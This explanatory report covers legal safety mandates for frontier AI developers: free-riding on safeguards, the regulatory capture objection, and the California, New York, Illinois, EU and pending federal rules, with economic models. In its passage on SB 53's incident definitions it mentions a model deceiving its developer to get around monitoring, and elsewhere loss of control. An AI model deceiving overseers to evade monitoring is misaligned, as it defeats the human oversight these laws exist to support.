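# Uniform safety mandates for AI developers as a remedy for free-riding, and the regulatory capture objection

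## Free-riding on safety and the idea of a common legal minimum

Uniform safety mandates are legal duties that apply to every company building the most capable AI models, before any harm occurs. They may require a company to publish its plans for handling severe risks, test a model before release, or report dangerous incidents to a government. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have argued over such duties since 2023 and have enacted some of them. Some heads of the companies that would be subject to these rules have asked for them. Supporters believe that careful companies want protection from careless competitors, but opponents suspect that the companies want to limit competition in general.

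The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the best known. Followers trail these leaders and compete by offering similar capability later, more cheaply or with fewer safeguards. A follower can be a startup or a large technology company that entered the field late.

### What safeguards cost and whom they protect

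Safeguards are the tests, restrictions, security measures and monitoring that a developer uses to prevent serious harm from its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a safety framework, a published document stating which severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The policy lists protections for models that could significantly help a person with a basic science education make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous material, and exempts some trusted users from them. Testers try to break the protections, and outsiders can earn a bounty for succeeding. The company also gathers intelligence on new jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and maintains security controls, because a thief who copied a model could run it without any protections.

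Safety measures cost money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that for some models, safety classifiers come close to 5% of the total cost of inference, the computing that answers users' requests. A developer that spends $100 million a year on inference for such a model would spend close to $5 million of it on classifiers. A competitor with the same technology and no classifiers could cut its prices by that amount or keep the difference. Delay can be a bigger disadvantage, because a competitor may release a similar model first while a developer holds its own back for more testing.

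The customer gets little for this money. Someone who pays for help with computer code gains nothing directly from a filter against bioweapon recipes, and the filter may occasionally block an innocent question. It protects the people who would fall ill in an attack, most of whom have never bought anything from the developer. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. When a developer removes its classifiers, it keeps the whole saving, while strangers bear most of the added risk. Amodei describes the situation as a negative externality and a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by cutting its protections even though all would do better if none did.

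The value of one company's safeguards also depends on what other developers do, a difficulty that ordinary pollution does not have. An attacker needs only one capable model without protections, so a careful developer's classifiers may just send that person to a competitor. Anthropic makes a similar argument about pausing development. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

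### Copying research and skipping safeguards

Free-riding means benefiting from others' safety work, or from the trust it creates, without sharing the burden. The term is used for two quite different practices, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from failing to distinguish them.

Once a leading company publishes a method for training a safer model or blocking dangerous answers, followers can copy it without repeating the years of research behind it. Leaders do not always object. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counts other companies' adoption of published safety techniques as part of Anthropic's purpose, under the name "Race to the Top". This copying benefits the public because it makes more models safer at little extra cost. The possible harm is that a company that cannot recover the cost of safety research may do less of it in the first place.

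A follower can also skip safety measures. It can leave out the classifiers, shorten the testing or spend less on security, and then compete on lower prices or greater speed. It may still profit from the public's confidence in AI products, which the careful companies paid to build. Imitation makes this problem worse, because each company that skips safety measures puts pressure on others to do the same.

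A common legal minimum addresses free-riding by developers that skip safety measures. If the law requires every developer to run classifiers of a certain quality, the competitor in the example above must also spend its $5 million, and the price gap closes. But a leader that chooses to do more than the law requires still pays for the extra measures alone.

A common legal minimum does very little to stop companies from copying a leader's safety research. It does not make followers pay for that research, and a duty to publish safety plans gives them more to copy. A mandate may well increase copying, because a company that must have a safeguard will look for the cheapest proven design. This is good for safety but does not compensate whoever paid for the design. The usual economic remedies for underfunded research are subsidies and shared funding, which are separate from a minimum standard.

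The companies' own documents give mixed evidence of how strong the temptation to skip safety measures is in practice. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had put its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in place on its own and "at reasonable costs". OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies had added classifiers of their own. The leading companies therefore spent money on this level of protection despite competition, at a time when they had no legal duty to do so.

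Leading developers have made some of their safety commitments depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic went further. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Its 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company justified this mainly by citing a collective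 action problem, in which nobody can reach the goal by acting alone.

These changes show that the companies treat competitors' conduct as a reason to promise less. They are weaker evidence that competition forced the change, because a company that wants looser commitments has an interest in blaming its competitors. Anthropic concedes that the scenario it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and the others race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

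### The proposed remedy and the objection to it

The remedy is a legal minimum level of safety that every covered developer must meet, whatever its competitors do. The argument for it rests on incentives and doesn't require anyone to have bad motives. In its endorsement of SB 53, a California bill on frontier models, Anthropic (2025) said that without the law companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the law would create "a level playing field". A press release from the California State Senate used the same phrase to explain why the bill would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into legal ones. A legal minimum could also assure careful companies that their competitors are being careful too. Anthropic has promised that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case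 for their safety, it will match or exceed them, and delay its own models until it can. Private companies rarely have that kind of evidence about each other, and a well-enforced law could supply some of it.

The objection is that leading companies ask for a legal minimum because it hurts their rivals. On this view the law is a case of regulatory capture, in which an industry uses its influence to bend rules away from the public interest and towards its own. Critics can point to Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, in which the company observed that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Such a rule costs the leaders little, while a company that has yet to build a safety department must pay for one. The timing also invites suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing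 to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed new rules for the whole industry. Karpf does not reject regulation, however. He agrees that commercial competition is pushing companies towards the worst outcomes, but objects to the industry policing itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture. Elsewhere Amodei has replied that the least responsible companies are the ones that oppose regulation most strongly.

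### From the licensing proposal to the calls for a slower pace

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress in 2023 for a federal agency that would license and audit AI models. By May 2025, he was asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). In between, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove as dangerous or more so.

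Binding rules arrived in 2025. Duties under the European Union's AI Act for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to the bill he had vetoed, on 29 September. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation. New York's governor signed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, in December. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the heaviest state proposals failed, while the lighter ones that mirrored the industry's existing practice became law.

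In 2026 industry leaders began to ask for stronger measures. In June the federal government set up a scheme for companies to give it access to models before release, but participation was voluntary. That same month Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough, and called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and a government power to block the release of dangerous models. In September he asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed the call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. A more detailed outline for legislation followed in November, but Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that it met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

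### Where the positions part

Much of the dispute comes down to whom the rules cover, who bears the cost, whether conduct changes and who escapes.

Safety mandates usually apply only to developers or models above a threshold of computing power, revenue or spending. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training, while the European Union applies its heaviest duties to models above 10^25, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. A high threshold addresses the objection that the rules crush small companies, because it exempts them. But it also lets any follower below the threshold skip safeguards, which is the behaviour the common minimum was meant to stop. No choice of threshold removes this tension entirely. Anthropic called California's figure an acceptable starting point and admitted that some powerful models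 might fall outside it.

Compliance cost is what a company spends to meet a rule beyond what it would have spent anyway, so it is low for a leader with safeguards in place and high for a follower without them. A supporter would say the follower is finally paying for protection it had skipped at the public's risk, while a critic would say it is paying an entry fee that the leaders helped to set. Which description fits depends on whether the money buys something that reduces danger, such as a working classifier, or something that doesn't, such as a report that no one reads. Amodei himself warns that overly prescriptive laws could produce "safety theater".

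It is harder to tell whether a mandate changes companies' conduct than whether they comply with it. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and makes them answerable for the commitments in it. Because each company writes its own commitments, the law sets a minimum for disclosure more than for protection. Four months after Newsom signed it, Amodei wrote that companies were still not required to keep their bioweapon classifiers. A developer that had promised classifiers in its framework would have to explain itself or revise the document before dropping them, which may deter some. But a developer that promised little to begin with could still save the $5 million in the earlier example.

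Some developers are beyond the reach of a given law. Some operate in other countries, and others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so a user can remove the protections the developer included. If strict rules in one place move risky development or use to another, the covered companies bear the cost of compliance while the danger remains. Anthropic's policy urges governments to harmonise their rules for this reason. Amodei's September plan extends to coordination between democratic and authoritarian states, "to the extent this is possible".

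## What the laws and codes require and whom they bind

A legal minimum for AI safety can take three forms. A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish how it handles severe risks, or to tell a government when something has gone wrong. A testing duty requires the developer or an outsider to examine the models or their safeguards. A blocking power lets a public authority keep a model off the market or remove it.

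These three forms put very different pressure on a developer that would rather not run the classifiers in the earlier example. Under a disclosure duty, it can skip them and save the $5 million unless it has promised to run them. A competent test would expose the missing protection, but the developer could keep selling the model unless failing the test had a legal consequence. An authority with the power to block the model could stop the sales. The American laws enacted so far mostly impose disclosure duties. Illinois has added outside audits, and the European Union combines all three forms.

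### California's disclosure law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

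Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* wrongly states that no current model meets the compute threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, put OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. California's threshold of 10^26 is only about five times higher, and Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, exceeds it. Developers rarely publish these figures, so the estimates are uncertain, but not by several orders of magnitude. The article also counts five to eight companies under the law, which could hardly be right if nobody were training models of that size.

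Most of the law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Information from the model does not count if it is already public in a similar form.

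Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, little of which concerns danger. The developer must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

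The definition of a critical safety incident leaves out some alarming events. Theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

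Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how they assess dangerous capabilities, what protections they apply, how they secure unreleased weights and how they handle risks from using their own models internally. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments for each new model and disclose how much outsiders took part in them. They must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months.

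A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Public criticism of the change may hurt a company that markets itself on safety but have little effect on one that doesn't.

California also protects some whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish or silence covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing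 or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it.

### New York's shorter deadline and Illinois's audits

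New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the amendment brought the law closer to California's. The two states now share the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue test and most of the duties. New York's legislature first approved penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version lowered these maximums to $1 million and $3 million, and again only large developers face penalties.

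The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so they cannot wait for a full investigation. The law also creates an office with rulemaking power within the state's Department of Financial Services, and large developers share its running costs. Unlike California's law, RAISE has no whistleblower protections of its own.

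A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the office can require more information. Although this requirement resembles a licence, it sets no safety standard that a developer must meet before filing. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives the fine for failing to file as $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, that is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue.

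Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties start a year later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its thresholds, 72-hour deadline and maximum penalties match New York's, and it includes whistleblower protections like California's.

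The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor must get access to unredacted documents, although the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises or take no copies. The auditor's report describes any material departures from the law's requirements and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

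The audit checks whether the developer has done what the law and its own framework require. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes this as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. The audit is a valuable check on a company that promises classifiers and quietly turns them off, but it does much less about a company that never promised them, because the statute sets no standard of adequate protection for the auditor to apply. Illinois law therefore requires an audit of the developer's conduct but leaves the testing of its models to the developer's framework.

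### The European Union's binding duties and its voluntary code

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 53, all providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two of these duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

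Article 55 adds safety duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, though a provider can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate smaller models, a power that CSIS contrasts with the fixed American thresholds. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate the models' systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

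The European minimum differs in kind from California's because it includes a duty to mitigate. SB 53 holds a large developer to the protections it chooses to describe. Under Article 55, a provider whose model could help someone make a biological weapon must reduce that risk whether or not it has promised to. The Act does not prescribe a particular safeguard, so a provider without classifiers could argue that other measures work as well. It would have to make that argument to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

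The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is separate from the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act still binds providers that refuse. A provider that follows the Code can use it to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55, while one that declines must show compliance by other adequate means.

The Code's safety and security chapter turns the brief wording of Article 55 into a procedure. A signatory writes a safety framework and examines each model for four specified risks: loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It decides in advance what level of risk it will accept and commits not to proceed with a model that exceeds that level. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model. Deadlines for a first incident report range from two days, for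 serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other harms.

The Code also calls for independent external evaluators, unless a signatory shows that its model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Act itself does not require outside evaluation. The European rules require less public disclosure than California's. Brookings notes that SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks, whereas the European system relies more on documents that only the regulator sees.

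The Commission's power to enforce these duties, including by fines, began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. Article 93 also allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Providers do not need permission to release a model, so this is not a licensing system.

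The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It did not postpone Articles 53 and 55. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance with those articles.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered | Core duty | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
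|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Optional, but large developers must disclose its extent | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | Similar to California, with 72-hour reporting and a filing duty | Optional, but large developers must disclose its extent | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |
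| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect January 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same thresholds as California | Similar to New York, plus an annual audit | Compulsory audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | None required | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
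| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Same dates as Article 53 | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | None required by the Act | Same as Article 53 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Framework, risk limits and a report on each model | External evaluators, with exceptions | None of its own; the Act's fines apply to breaches of the Act |

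### The bills still pending

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July 2026 with Democratic support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill's requirements rise with the size of the developer.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, keeps the compute threshold of 10^26 but adds a spending test. A large frontier developer is one that has earned more than $50 million in revenue over the past 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the same period. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The revenue threshold for large developers is far lower than California's, so it would cover well-funded companies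 that have only begun to sell their products. Because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests, a company that spent billions on research and sold almost nothing would fall outside both tiers.

Large developers would have to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year, much as in Illinois, but the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for the frameworks. Companies would therefore have less freedom to set weak standards for themselves. The bill also drops California's condition that stolen weights or loss of control must lead to injury, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident.

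For very large developers, the bill provides for assessments by private independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. Applicants for a licence would have to prove their independence from the AI industry and submit a plan for judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give assessors a reason to be strict, which an auditor dependent on repeat business may lack.

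The assessors would check not only whether developers had kept their promises but also whether a model reaches "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is substantive but hard to apply, because two honest assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about, for example, whether a given speedup in medical research justifies a small increase in the chance of an epidemic.

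Massachusetts is considering S. 2630, a bill that follows the California model. According to CSIS, the bill would leave outside evaluation optional but require developers to disclose whether they used it. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require outside audits, but it was not close to final approval in June 2026. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes the vetoed SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

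### Where federal pre-emption stands

Federal law can displace state law, which is called pre-emption. A national AI law could replace the states' different rules with a single minimum, or could remove them and put little in their place. Congress has not passed a law that displaces the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it.

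An executive order that President Donald Trump issued in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with laws his administration considers onerous. The order cannot repeal state laws, so they stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national framework and pre-empt burdensome state laws.

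A bipartisan proposal followed in June, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this wording could displace all three state frontier laws. But the draft also contains its own duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and provisions for independent verifiers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

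The FRONTIER Act followed the next month, and its sponsors presented national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House by 17 September, but none had reached the floor for a vote. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to meet transparency rules, report incidents and undergo outside audits.

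California and New York can each accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own, provided the federal standard is at least as strict. New York also requires copies of the reports. Illinois would accept federal compliance for its whole act, but only if the federal rules include equivalent outside audits. California's provision covers only federal laws, regulations and guidance, and only for incident reporting, although Brookings gives the EU AI Act as an example of a standard the state would accept. A company that complies with the EU act must therefore still publish its framework in California.

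For now, federal testing before release depends on agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government can sometimes restrict a model by other means, such as the export control directive it issued on 12 June 2026, which blocked people without US citizenship from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But an order aimed at one company's products does not set a common minimum standard for its competitors.

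### Who falls outside each rule

None of these rules is uniform in the way the free-riding argument requires. A startup that spent $2 billion training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earned $40 million in the past three years would be a frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois, but not a large one. It would have to publish basic facts about its model and report incidents, but it would need no safety framework, and Illinois would not require an audit. Its revenue would also be too low to trigger the framework and audit duties in the FRONTIER Act as introduced. If it sold the model in Europe, it would face all the duties in Article 55.

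A technology company with a model trained using 5 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the three state frontier laws, however large its revenue, although the model would be above the European threshold. New York also exempts universities in the state for their academic research. Brookings reports a worry that companies might train just below 10^26 operations, or arrange their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. The states count affiliates' revenue, which makes it harder to stay under the revenue limit, but staying under the compute limit requires only a slightly smaller training run.

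In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions to keep up with the frontier of development.

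Raising the threshold as leading developers use more computing power could widen the gap. Suppose models trained with 10^26 operations are dangerous enough to need safeguards today, and in three years the leaders are using 10^28. If lawmakers raise the threshold to match, a follower that then builds a model equal to today's best will fall outside the law, although its model will be no less dangerous than the ones the law covers now. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to set thresholds according to which models and developers present catastrophic risk, which is a better test for this purpose. But the bill as introduced lets the department only raise the thresholds. If followers learn to produce dangerous capabilities with less computing power, the department would need a new act of Congress to lower the threshold and cover them.

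## The case that mandates remove the advantage of skipping safeguards

Coverage thresholds matter because the case for mandates depends on what a developer expects its competitors to do. A common minimum protects a careful developer only against competitors that must also meet it.

### How supporters make the argument

Anthropic applied the argument to disclosure when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. A developer that publishes its test results gives critics and competitors information that a secretive developer withholds. Anthropic wanted a market "where disclosure is mandatory, not optional", so that openness would not put a developer at a disadvantage. It contrasted this disclosure requirement with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of earlier proposals.

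By June 2026, Amodei wanted more than transparency. He explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had favoured transparency while the risks were too vague to write good rules against, but that they had since become concrete. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, outside testers would examine each model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only on those grounds. A developer would gain nothing by skipping the tests, because it could not sell a model that had not passed them.

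His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, extended the argument to the speed of AI development. Amodei warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and asked governments to make its competitors do the same.

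In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation:

1. risk assessment requirements
2. testing and auditing
3. embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors
5. pacing the frontier as a whole

The case for a common rule is strongest for the last two. A company can pay for an audit and still keep up with its competitors, but one that slows its research when others don't may fall behind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses passages in which Amodei also calls for federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, and for companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

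Groups with no AI models to sell make a similar case. Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and others signed a letter to the Senate that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published on 16 September. The signatories argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies.

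### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms sell similar models, and each must decide whether to pay for a safeguard. The figures below are invented and show each firm's annual profit in millions of dollars.

| | Firm B safeguards | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A safeguards** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 35, B earns 60 |
| **Firm A skips** | A earns 60, B earns 35 | A earns 45, B earns 45 |

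If B safeguards, A earns 60 by skipping and 50 by safeguarding. If B skips, A earns 45 by skipping and 35 by safeguarding. So A earns 10 more by skipping whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both skip and earn 45, although each would have earned 50 if both had paid for the safeguard.

Now suppose a mandate fines any firm that skips the safeguards. The expected fine, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the fine, must exceed the $10 million gained by skipping. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine must be above $20 million. If it catches one in ten, the fine must be above $100 million. In this example, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too low even with certain detection, unless the state could prove many violations. Audits raise the chance of detection, so the fine can be smaller.

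When the expected fine is high enough, both firms adopt safeguards, earn 50 each, and pay no fine. Each earns 5 more than it would with no rule, which is why a company might sincerely ask for a law that restricts it.

That result depends on the firms earning less when both skip safeguards than when neither does. In the example they do, perhaps because accidents make customers trust AI less. If customers didn't react and each firm earned 55 when both skipped, a mandate would cost each of them 5. The public might still need the rule, since the table leaves out harm to bystanders, but the firms would no longer have this reason to want it.

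The result also depends on which developers the law covers. Suppose it binds A, the leader, but exempts B, a follower. A must safeguard and earns 35, while B skips safeguards and earns 60. A would have earned 45 with no rule and 50 under a law that also covered B.

A leading developer that supports mandates to avoid losing customers to rivals that skip safeguards should resist exemptions for serious competitors, but could accept them for firms too weak to take those customers. Anthropic's position on SB 53 fits that pattern. It welcomed the exemptions for startups, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models, and worried that the compute threshold would miss some powerful models. But a company that wanted to burden its competitors would also favour broad coverage of them, so this preference does not distinguish the two motives.

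The problem changes if a firm that skips alone earns 48 instead of 60, perhaps because customers notice and object. Each firm then does best by copying the other. It earns more by safeguarding if the other safeguards (50 against 48) and more by skipping if the other skips (45 against 35). Firms in this position need trustworthy information about each other more than the threat of a large fine. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety when it has strong evidence of it makes commercial sense here. In the original table, a firm interested only in profit would break such a promise to earn the extra 10.

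### What economists have found about minimum quality

In the example, a firm either has a safeguard or lacks it. Economists have studied the more general case of a minimum quality standard, a legal floor on the quality or safety of what firms may sell.

*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models firms that compete on both quality and price, and pay a fixed cost that rises with the quality they choose. Firms that sell near-identical products have to compete on price, so a low-quality seller has a reason to stay well below the high-quality one. A minimum standard forces the low-quality seller to improve. The high-quality seller already met the standard, but it raises its quality too, to restore some of the gap.

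Suppose two firms' products have qualities of 10 and 4, and a floor lifts the lower one to 6. The leader might respond by moving to 11, which narrows the gap from 6 to 5. The firms then compete harder on price, and prices fall relative to quality. Ronnen found that all consumers end up better off and that more of them buy. He added that the case for a floor is stronger when better products also protect people who did not buy them, as safety products do.

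This also bears on the capture objection. In Ronnen's market, a minimum standard that the leader already meets brings its competitor closer in quality and intensifies price competition, so the leader has some reason to oppose it. If real AI leaders support such a standard, either their market differs from Ronnen's or they expect some other benefit.

In Ronnen's analysis, customers pay for quality, but few AI customers would pay more for a better bioweapon filter. A leader that wants to stand out would therefore improve its model's speed or accuracy rather than its filter. The minimum standard would still make the follower install a filter, but the leader might not improve its own further.

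The result also depends on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, kept the fixed cost of quality but had firms choose how much to sell instead of what price to charge. A mild standard then always reduced total welfare. One likely reason is that firms competing on quantity undercut each other less, so the standard gives buyers a smaller price benefit to offset the cost of higher quality. Total welfare in such models usually counts only the gains of buyers and sellers, so protection for outsiders could still justify the standard.

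AI developers compete on both price and quantity. They can change prices quickly, but the computing capacity they have bought limits how much they can sell. Valletti's model is probably the better guide when chips are scarce, and Ronnen's when developers have capacity to spare.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

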